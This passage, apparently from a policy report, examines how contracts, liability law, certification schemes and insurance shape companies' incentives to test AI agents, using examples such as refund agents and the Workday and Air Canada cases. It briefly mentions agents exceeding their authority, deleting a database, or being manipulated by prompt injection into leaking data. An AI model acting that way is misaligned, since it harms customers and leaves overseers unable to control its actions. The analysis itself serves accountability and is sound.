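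Regulation can strengthen a bank's bargaining position. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* points to EU financial rules as a model for written access rights, control over subcontractors and exit arrangements with important technology suppliers. A vendor that rejects terms its clients' regulators expect may lose a whole industry's business. According to Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, legal software providers often accept duties of confidentiality that consumer AI companies don't, so that lawyers can use the software without losing legal privilege. This shows that vendors will change their terms to reach a valuable market, though these duties don't include a warranty of accuracy.

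Some large buyers do seem to be getting stronger terms. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports that sophisticated buyers are asking for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to results. Vendors resist some of these demands, but more deals now include accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix poor output. Shelkey negotiates such contracts at the law firm Morgan Lewis, which gives him access to deals that outsiders can't see. However, the article doesn't name the parties or give any numbers. Public examples are rare because of confidentiality terms like Salesforce's.

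Better evidence comes from American local government. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, asks vendors to complete a form with 23 open questions, including how well their systems perform. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure but gave no figure. Some of the other vendors gave figures that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

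The coalition made little use of its bargaining power. Vendors had to submit the form to join, but the coalition mainly checked that they had completed it, not whether the answers were accurate or useful. It also published the forms in a searchable register, which encouraged vendors to treat them as advertising. One official described a vendor that gave frank, imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots and tests for the evaluation.

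Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared public-records laws would expose their answers to competitors, and one described its methods as "our edge". This is a good reason to keep prompts and designs private, but a count of failures in 1,000 trials reveals very little about how a vendor built its agent. A list of successful attacks is more sensitive and should go only to people who need it to protect the system. Vendors also complained that they couldn't see how providers had trained the underlying models, but they can measure how often their own finished agent fails without that information.

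Cost is a stronger objection. If each of a vendor's 200 clients demanded a full test at $26,000, the tests would cost $5.2 million. One full test of the shared software, plus a 500-conversation test of each client's policy at $1,700, would cost $366,000. Even the short tests would catch most of the bad agents.

Even a single full test could be too expensive for a start-up with three clients, so strict testing requirements might leave buyers with only a few large vendors to choose from. A buyer can reduce this risk by paying for the first test and by requiring less testing when an agent can't spend money or change records. A start-up without a reputation also has the most to gain from a good result. Most of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often as a way to stand out. Eight of the nine people interviewed worked at companies with 50 or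 fewer staff. But these vendors had chosen to join a coalition on AI governance, so they may be keener on testing than most.

A small buyer that can't get a warranty or a higher cap should concentrate on permission to test, exportable logs, notice of changes and a short contract, all of which cost the vendor little. If the retailer discovers after a month that its agent has a 1% failure rate, it has already lost about $67,000. With a monthly contract, it can then leave without owing the further $137,500 that a non-cancellable annual contract would require.

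## How liability law affects the incentive to test

A contract binds only the companies that signed it. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent send out replacement parts, and a fault makes the agent ship the wrong battery for some electric heaters. One battery catches fire, injures the family next door and destroys their home, causing $2 million of harm. The family never agreed to the liability cap in the retailer's contract with the agent's vendor, so it can sue both companies for the full amount. The damages the companies expect to pay in such cases affect how much they will spend on testing.

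### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

Under the law of negligence, a company pays for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. If a precaution costs *B*, and would have prevented a loss of size *L* that had probability *P*, leaving it out is negligent when

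*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the battery fault has a 10% chance of causing such a fire within a year. A $20,000 test would find the fault, and an $80,000 repair would remove it. Together they cost $100,000 and prevent an expected loss of $200,000, so a vendor that does neither is negligent. If the repair cost $300,000, the vendor could leave the fault alone and owe the family nothing.

Under strict liability, the vendor would pay for the fire however careful it had been. It would still spend the $100,000, because that is less than $200,000. The main difference is that the family wouldn't have to prove the vendor was careless. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that American courts won't impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in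 its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms about reasonable precautions are still emerging.

A Georgia court's ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how hard it can be to prove that an AI developer was negligent. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI pointed to its work on reducing such errors and its warnings to users. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and the court ruled for OpenAI.

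A vendor that skips tests can't safely assume a court will find this reasonable just because its competitors skip them too. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may not need to examine its software.

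### Responsibility for what an agent says or does

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot. While booking a flight after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

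Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a passenger. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, even though another page of the airline's website gave the correct policy. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but California has adopted a similar principle by statute. Since January 2026, a company there can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

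Small losses like Moffatt's still give companies little reason to test, because few people sue over them. If an airline's chatbot misled 1,000 customers in the same way and ten of them sued, the airline would pay about C$8,100 for roughly C$650,000 of harm.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the vendor of screening software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the judge reasoned that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

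In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed a nationwide group claim for age discrimination against Workday to proceed. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that in June 2026 the court also allowed claims that the software may penalise signs of disability, such as employment gaps. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

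Chang would distinguish vendors whose software influences the decision from those that supply a mere tool, such as a database without scores. The refund agent's vendor would be in the first group, but a customer wrongly refused a refund couldn't rely on *Mobley* directly, because that case was decided under employment statutes. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* notes that the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, which could also lead to claims against the employers on it.

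In other cases, plaintiffs argue that AI is a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued the chatbot's developer over her teenage son's suicide. A federal court in Florida let her product liability claim proceed in May 2025, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harms, according to Axios, and patients had sued health insurers over AI systems that allegedly denied them care.

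### The EU's new product liability rules

For products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, the EU's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that sells a defective agent under its own name has to compensate people the agent injures, even if the company was careful, and can't limit this liability by contract. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a maker is also liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software.

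The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover lost money. It also doesn't cover discrimination on its own. The family next door could therefore use it, but Moffatt and Mobley could not have.

The rules on evidence may affect testing more than the wider definition of a product does. Once a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which would include test records. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely. The company can rebut each presumption, and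 good test results would help it do so.

A vendor that has never tested its agent doesn't break the disclosure rule, because it has no results to disclose, but it has little to offer in rebuttal. It also can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the defect. The directive's defence for unknown defects applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries can remove this defence. Finland excludes it and Germany keeps it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

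At least four of the 27 member states have passed laws to implement the directive. In August, Reed Smith counted three (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). It also counted drafts in another twelve and found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria published a draft that month, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts would apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

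The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for losses such as Moffatt's therefore still depend on each country's own law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

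### Bills in the United States

Congress has passed none of the several AI liability proposals before it. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). People could then sue developers over bad design, missing warnings, broken express warranties or unreasonably dangerous defects (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). A vendor that stated a failure rate in writing might therefore have to defend it in court.

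Two drafts from 2026 center on a duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, which would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the other, a Senate draft from September, would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

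In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, reported the following week, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Of these proposals, it most directly addresses harm to people who have no contract with the developer or operator.

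For now, Americans harmed by AI depend on state law and older federal statutes. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on liability and independent testing of advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), though President Trump could veto them.

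### When a test creates evidence against the vendor

If the battery vendor tests its agent, finds nothing and keeps good records, it can use them to help prove reasonable care. But if it finds the fault and ships the agent anyway, its records prove that it knew of the danger, and a jury may add punitive damages. A vendor may therefore prefer not to test.

Suppose the family has a 30% chance of winning if the vendor never tested, because negligence is hard to prove, and a 90% chance if records show that the vendor knew. The expected harm is still $200,000. The first row of the table gives the vendor's expected costs under these assumptions, including testing and repair but excluding punitive damages. The other rows give its expected costs under different liability rules.

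| Rule | Don't test | Test, don't repair | Test and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $60,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Vendor can keep test results secret | $60,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Untested vendors have to prove they took care, and lose 80% of cases | $160,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability, and the family always wins | $200,000 | $220,000 | $100,000 |

Under ordinary negligence, it is cheapest for the vendor not to test, even though testing and repair would prevent twice as much harm as they cost. Keeping test results secret removes most of the penalty for testing but gives the vendor no reason to repair the faults it finds. The vendor changes its behaviour only when failing to test becomes expensive.

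American courts generally don't let victims use a repair made after an accident as proof that the product was defective, because otherwise companies might leave dangerous products unrepaired. This rule doesn't protect tests done before the accident.

Legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of court, may protect test results. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday didn't have to give Mobley's lawyers the data from its bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were run for legal advice rather than for business, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also decided that Workday had not waived the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned the testing. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests while withholding the results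 from people who claim its product harmed them.

Privilege of this kind makes it harder for a buyer to get evidence. Favro warns in *AI Governance* that a company may lose the protection if it circulates the data beyond the people who need it for legal advice. A vendor could cite that risk to refuse to share the data with a retailer or an insurer. The retailer can avoid the problem by making the acceptance test and quarterly checks ordinary contractual duties, which gives them a business purpose. The vendor's lawyers would then run their own investigations separately. Secrecy is harder to arrange in Europe because, as Reed Smith notes, many member states don't recognise privilege for in-house lawyers.

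Protected reporting would let others learn from a fault without giving victims an admission to use in court. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the violation was unintentional, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. For AI agents, the law could protect the report but still let courts obtain the underlying logs, so that victims lose no evidence they would otherwise have had. Protection alone doesn't give the vendor a reason to repair the fault, so the law could also withdraw it if a serious fault is left unrepaired.

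### Rewards for certified products

Some proposals would protect companies from liability if their products pass an outside test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability the "stick" and immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure the "carrot". The best-known version relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to test AI products. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed such bodies.

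A new law could reward certification by making it an affirmative defence, so that a company wins the case if it proves its product was certified. A weaker reward would be a presumption of reasonable care, which the victim could overcome with evidence that the company was careless. Even without a new law, a court can treat a certificate as evidence of care, though not as conclusive evidence.

Similar laws already exist. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards an affirmative defence against some data breach claims. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing, including red teaming. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence doesn't affect private lawsuits.

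Supporters argue that a licensed tester understands AI better than a jury does, and that with a clear standard, vendors know how much testing is enough. Immunity would also protect a careful vendor from a mistaken verdict. But immunity is worth no more than the liability it removes, so it encourages testing only when that liability is already large. In the battery example, a vendor that expects to pay $60,000 if it doesn't test won't spend $100,000 to earn immunity.

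The more serious objection is that the law would protect companies that pass weak tests. Suppose a lenient verifier charges $10,000 and misses the battery fault. If the certificate is a complete defence, the vendor pays $10,000 and the family bears the whole $2 million loss. If it creates a presumption that cuts the family's chance of winning from 30% to 15%, the vendor expects to pay $40,000, including the certificate. Either way, the weak certificate is cheaper than not testing, and the fault stays in the agent. Verifiers would also compete for vendors' fees, and in Gujarat that arrangement led auditors to report dirty plants as clean.

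Licensing verifiers helps only if the government retests some of the products they certify and withdraws licences from verifiers that miss obvious faults. The law could also limit a vendor's protection from liability to the version the verifier tested and the kinds of failure it tested for. A certificate that covers only prompt injection would then be no defence to a claim about another kind of failure. A vendor that hid a known fault should lose the protection altogether.

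Another safeguard comes from the US SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products the government has approved but requires them to carry insurance, so that victims have a source of compensation. The case for a rebuttable presumption with these limits seems reasonably good, but a complete defence is much harder to justify while there are few settled methods for testing agents.

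### False claims about tests

A vendor that exaggerates its results faces a different kind of liability. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. The FTC's order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims about accuracy.

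In 2024, Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. The attorney general considered this figure probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. To support such a claim at 95% confidence, a company would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe hallucination.

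Sellers to the US government risk much more under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim. Suppose a vendor uses an invented test report to win a $150,000 contract to supply the refund agent to a federal agency, then sends twelve monthly invoices. If a court counts the whole fee as the loss, the vendor owes $450,000 plus at least $168,000 in penalties. Employees who know about the fraud have a reason to report it, because they can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money.

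The defence contractor MorseCorp paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a False Claims Act case. It had reported a cybersecurity score of 104 to the Defense Department, on a scale from −203 to 110. In 2022, an outside consultant put the true score at −142, but the company didn't correct its report for almost a year. The consultant's assessment was useful evidence of what MorseCorp knew. Avoiding the assessment would not have been safe either, because the act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge.

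These laws punish false statements, though, and a vendor that says nothing about its tests has made no false statement about them. Under the False Claims Act, the false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. Federal agencies rarely ask sellers for a measured failure rate, so there is seldom a figure for the Act to cover. An agency that wants the Act's protection has to make the figure a condition of the contract.

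### Companies that can't pay

Even under strict liability, a company may not test its product if it couldn't pay the full damages. For an uninsured start-up with $400,000 in assets, the battery fault has an expected cost of only $40,000 instead of $200,000. Testing and repairs would cost $100,000, so the start-up would rather take the risk. Only a company with at least $1 million to lose would find testing and repairs worth the money.

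Making several companies each responsible for the whole loss helps the victim, who can collect from whichever of them has money. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, takes this approach for the most advanced AI models. It treats the model's developer as the manufacturer and voids business contracts that shift the developer's liability onto others. A developer with billions of dollars would then have a reason to check who builds on its model. It might also refuse to serve start-ups, or charge them for faults they introduced themselves.

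*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. To deter catastrophes too large to insure, it recommends expanding punitive damages so that companies pay extra for smaller accidents. Compulsory insurance deals most directly with the start-up's problem. An insurer that covers the start-up for $2 million has an expected loss of $200,000 a year, or almost nothing once the start-up has tested and repaired the agent. The insurer can therefore require the $100,000 of work as a condition of cover, or charge a premium that makes skipping the work more expensive than doing it.

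## What insurers cover, exclude and ask for

An insurer has a reason to demand tests and repairs only if it would have to pay when the agent fails. Many companies can't tell whether any of their insurers would have to pay, because they usually hold several policies, each meant for a different kind of claim, and most of the wording predates AI agents.

| Policy | What it usually pays for | Example | Likely dispute |
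|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Outsiders' injuries and property damage, and harms such as defamation | An agent ships the wrong battery and starts a fire | Whether a new AI exclusion applies |
| Professional liability | Clients' losses from faulty work | A retailer sues the vendor of its refund agent | Whether the agent's mistake counts as faulty professional work |
| Cyber | The costs of a security breach | A hidden instruction makes an agent reveal customers' data | Whether tricking an agent counts as unauthorised access |
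| Crime | Money lost to theft or fraud | A fraudster talks an agent into a $5,000 refund | Whether the fraudster had to deceive a person |
| Employment practices | Discrimination claims | Screening software rejects older applicants | Whether the employer checked for bias |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against a company's managers | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about AI | Whether the managers knew the claims were false |

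None of these policies covers an ordinary wrongful refund. When the refund agent misreads a date and sends $400 to an honest customer, nobody sues, breaks into a system or commits fraud. The retailer therefore bears the $80,000 annual loss from these refunds itself.

In September 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It cites an industry comparison of 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, the comparison lists 13 as covered, nine as partly covered and 90 as excluded. These counts understate the available cover, because a company needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss.

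### Why silent coverage causes disputes

Silent coverage is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes them. The insurer didn't charge for the risk, so it has a reason to contest a large claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same AI loss can be described as a cyber incident, a professional error or a crime. Each insurer can then argue that the loss belongs under another policy.

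Cyber policies are especially poorly suited to AI agents. Most of them assume a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data, as Rooprai and Saini (2026) explain in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*. An agent can cause a loss without such an event, for example by deleting a database with permissions its owner gave it. The insurer may also refuse to pay for what an agent did on its own if the policy covers the acts of a "user" and defines a user as an employee or contractor. Rooprai and Saini report that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording.

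In earlier technology disputes, large sums have depended on policy wording that nobody wrote with the loss in mind. After the NotPetya cyberattack disrupted the drug company Merck in 2017, its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The dispute concerned about $1.4 billion and ended in a settlement in January 2024. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend the company against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

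According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by AIUC and co-authors from insurers and AI companies estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced. AIUC sells explicit AI coverage, so it benefits if buyers worry about silent coverage. But the estimate is plausible, since few policies mentioned AI until recently.

### The new exclusions

An insurer can end the uncertainty by excluding AI losses. Many American insurers use standard wording drafted by the ISO division of Verisk, a data company. Since January 2026, Verisk has offered three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to their policies. Insurance Journal published Verisk's summary of each.

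| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes | Effect on two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Could remove cover for both the battery fire and a chatbot's defamatory answer |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | Could remove cover for the defamatory answer but not the fire |
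| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | Could remove cover for the fire |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. In the battery case, the insurer could argue that the harm began when an agent built on a language model chose the wrong part. The retailer could reply that the fire arose from the battery, and that the agent's choice was an ordinary shipping mistake. Leung and colleagues expect the general liability exclusions to apply in practice to more than the few threats the wording plainly names.

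W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies, which applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that wording would let Berkley refuse to cover an accounting firm sued over an ordinary arithmetic mistake if the client wrongly alleged that the firm had used a chatbot. The exclusion also applies to claims over a company's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI, or over its own policies on using AI.

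Much more is known about how many insurers want these exclusions than about how many use them. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions by September 2026, most of them with Verisk's forms. CSIS also cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. But filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, has filed for one but says it has no current plans to use it.

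Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt them quickly in most kinds of policy, though she said an insurer that excludes AI may lose clients to one that doesn't. Most business policies last a year, so many companies will find out only at their next renewal whether their insurer has adopted the forms.

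Insurers are reacting partly to lawsuits. American cases involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone, according to data from the insurance firm Testudo. But growth from a small base is a poor guide to the cost of the average claim, which is hard to predict. CSIS contrasts the C$812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot's mistake with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

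More exclusions may follow, since Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting wording specifically for AI agents. A company can check whether its current policy lists any of the three form numbers, and ask its broker before each renewal whether the insurer plans to add one.

### Policies that name AI failures

A company that wants more certainty can buy affirmative coverage, which names AI failures as insured events. These are the main products for which public descriptions give a reasonably clear picture:

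| Product | Buyer | Insured failures | Maximum cover | What the insurer examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Mainly vendors that guarantee their AI's performance | Results worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Set for each guarantee | Its own evaluation of the AI, then regular performance reports |
| Armilla | Companies exposed to losses from AI | Underperformance, invented answers and regulatory violations | $25 million | Probably includes the AI's performance |
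| AIUC | Vendors of certified agents | Harm such as data leaks and wrong answers | $50 million | An AIUC-1 certificate, with outside tests every three months |
| Testudo | Medium and large companies using generative AI | Lawsuits over that use | Not stated | Unclear |
| HSB | Small businesses | Liability claims that the new exclusions may remove | Depends on the partner insurer | Unclear |
| Cowbell AI Liability | Small and medium-sized US businesses using agents | The buyer's own losses and outsiders' claims | Not announced | Monitoring, the agent's authority and governance |
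| Cowbell Prime One | US companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Cyber losses, including AI incidents | $10 million | Unclear |

**Munich Re** has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the buyer agree on how well the AI should perform, and the policy pays if it does worse. Suppose the refund agent's vendor guarantees a failure rate of at most 0.1%, but the true rate is 0.3%. The retailer makes 400 more wrongful refunds a year than the guarantee allows, at a cost of $160,000. The vendor owes the retailer that amount, and the insurer reimburses the vendor up to the policy's limit. This would help a small vendor afford to honour its guarantee, which was a problem with the contract terms described earlier.

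**Armilla** sells policies on behalf of insurers including Chaucer and Axis Capital, and has links to Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors share unusual risks. It also sells warranties on AI products, so it probably examines how some of those products perform. Leung and colleagues report that Armilla uses published lists of AI threats to price the warranties, but such lists don't show how often each threat occurs.

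**AIUC** ties its cover to the certificate described earlier. The insurance might cover, for example, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data or a financial assistant that misquotes tax information (Fortune, 2025).

**Testudo** began selling cover in January 2026, in partnership with Gallagher Re and MIT. Its policy covers lawsuits, so a retailer couldn't use it to recover refunds its agent sent by mistake. **HSB**, a Munich Re company, launched its small-business product in March. According to the review site Insure Your Agent, HSB sells the cover only as an add-on to other insurers' policies. Small add-ons like this rarely bring in enough premium to pay for testing each client's agent.

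Other insurers have added AI to existing policies. CFC put explicit AI wording into seven of its products in June 2026, and Coalition covers some AI failures in its cyber policies. AXA XL's cyber add-on covers poisoned training data and some breaches of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a retailer using an agent built on someone else's model would not be covered. Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI. The answers make companies easier to compare but do not measure any agent's behaviour.

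### Cowbell's policy for agents

Cowbell's policy comes closest to covering the refund agent's mistakes. The company announced it in November 2026, but cover isn't available until 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes the insured event as an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. The policy may pay to investigate the failure, correct the agent's output and replace money the business can't recover. It may also cover claims by customers and runaway usage charges, for instance when an agent gets stuck in a loop.

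*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes some of Cowbell's own examples. In one, an agent misreads approval records and pays suppliers twice, and one supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money. In another, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue over the penalties.

Coverage for wrongful refunds is less certain. Cowbell describes the insured transaction losses as money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. An agent that misreads a return date and sends $400 has produced inaccurate output, but it has stayed below its $500 limit and nobody has manipulated it. The retailer would have to argue that misapplying the refund policy counts as a failed control.

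The deductible, the part of each loss that the buyer pays, could matter just as much. Suppose it is $10,000 per incident and a retailer loses $80,000 through 200 wrongful refunds of $400 each. If the insurer treats them as 200 incidents, it pays nothing, because each loss is below the deductible. If it treats them as one incident with a common cause, it pays $70,000. A retailer should therefore ask for wording that combines losses from the same fault. The retailer will still pay for routine mistakes with different causes.

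Cowbell assesses how well applicants can monitor their AI tools, what the tools may do, and which controls apply. It calls these factors observability, autonomy and governance. They are sensible factors to assess, since an agent with a low spending limit is a smaller risk. But two retailers with the same logs, limits and staff could get the same assessment even if one agent failed in 0.1% of conversations and the other in 1%. Cowbell also offers connectors to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Bacudo reports that businesses can use these to access the risk factors, but that is different from Cowbell measuring how often an agent makes mistakes.

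The policy is "non-admitted", which means Cowbell doesn't need the usual state approval for its wording and prices. That makes it easier to insure a new risk. But the buyer usually has no protection from a state guarantee fund if the insurer goes bankrupt.

### How many insurers depend on tests

Of the established products, only Munich Re's aiSure and AIUC's policy clearly depend on evidence of how the AI behaves, though Armilla's probably does too. Even for AIUC, it is unclear how much test results affect the price or whether a high failure rate leads it to refuse cover, because its published requirements set no maximum failure rate.

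Several start-ups promise something similar. Mount offers to scan and red-team a company's agents, fix weaknesses and insure the remaining risk. If it does this for every client, it would be another insurer that depends on behavioural evidence. Klaimee calculates a risk score to set the price, and promises insurance, an evaluation and a certificate within 24 hours. A computer can run thousands of standard attacks in that time, but a person would need 650 hours to work out the correct outcomes for 7,800 of a retailer's own conversations. So the score can't depend on a full test like the one described earlier unless the client has already done one.

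Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that it wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Continuous monitoring would produce better evidence than an annual test, because it would record how the current version of the agent behaves with real customers. But the client would have to let Harbor see much of its business, and any fault in the monitoring software could affect every agent at once.

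Demand for AI cover seems high. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers that CSIS cites, more than 90% said they needed it and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. These answers did not commit them to buying it, however, and the market is still small. CSIS calls the specialised products "boutique" and puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client, while Rooprai and Saini put the whole cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025.

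Limits of that size are far too low for the largest AI companies. OpenAI reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. But a $25 million limit is more than enough for a retailer worried about a $2 million data leak. The retailer has more reason to worry about exclusions, deductibles and what counts as an insured event.

### The ElevenLabs policy

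ElevenLabs, which makes software for voice agents, provides the best-documented case of insurance tied to behavioural tests. In February 2026, it announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy for AI voice agents backed by AIUC-1. Businesses use its agents, which it says number more than three million, for customer support, sales and scheduling.

To qualify, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC based the scenarios on documented failures, including invented answers and prompt injections. ElevenLabs says the results give insurers the risk profile they need, and that companies can now insure against, for example, an agent misinforming a customer.

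The announcement omits the insurer, the limit, the premium and the number of failed tests, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. If all 5,835 tests succeeded, were independent and were divided equally among the 14 categories, there would be about 417 tests in each, which supports an upper bound of 0.7% on the failure rate per category. An insurer could use that to reject a very bad agent. But for a business with 200,000 conversations a year, a rate of 0.7% would mean 1,400 failures. This bound also wouldn't apply to ordinary calls, because ElevenLabs describes the tests as adversarial.

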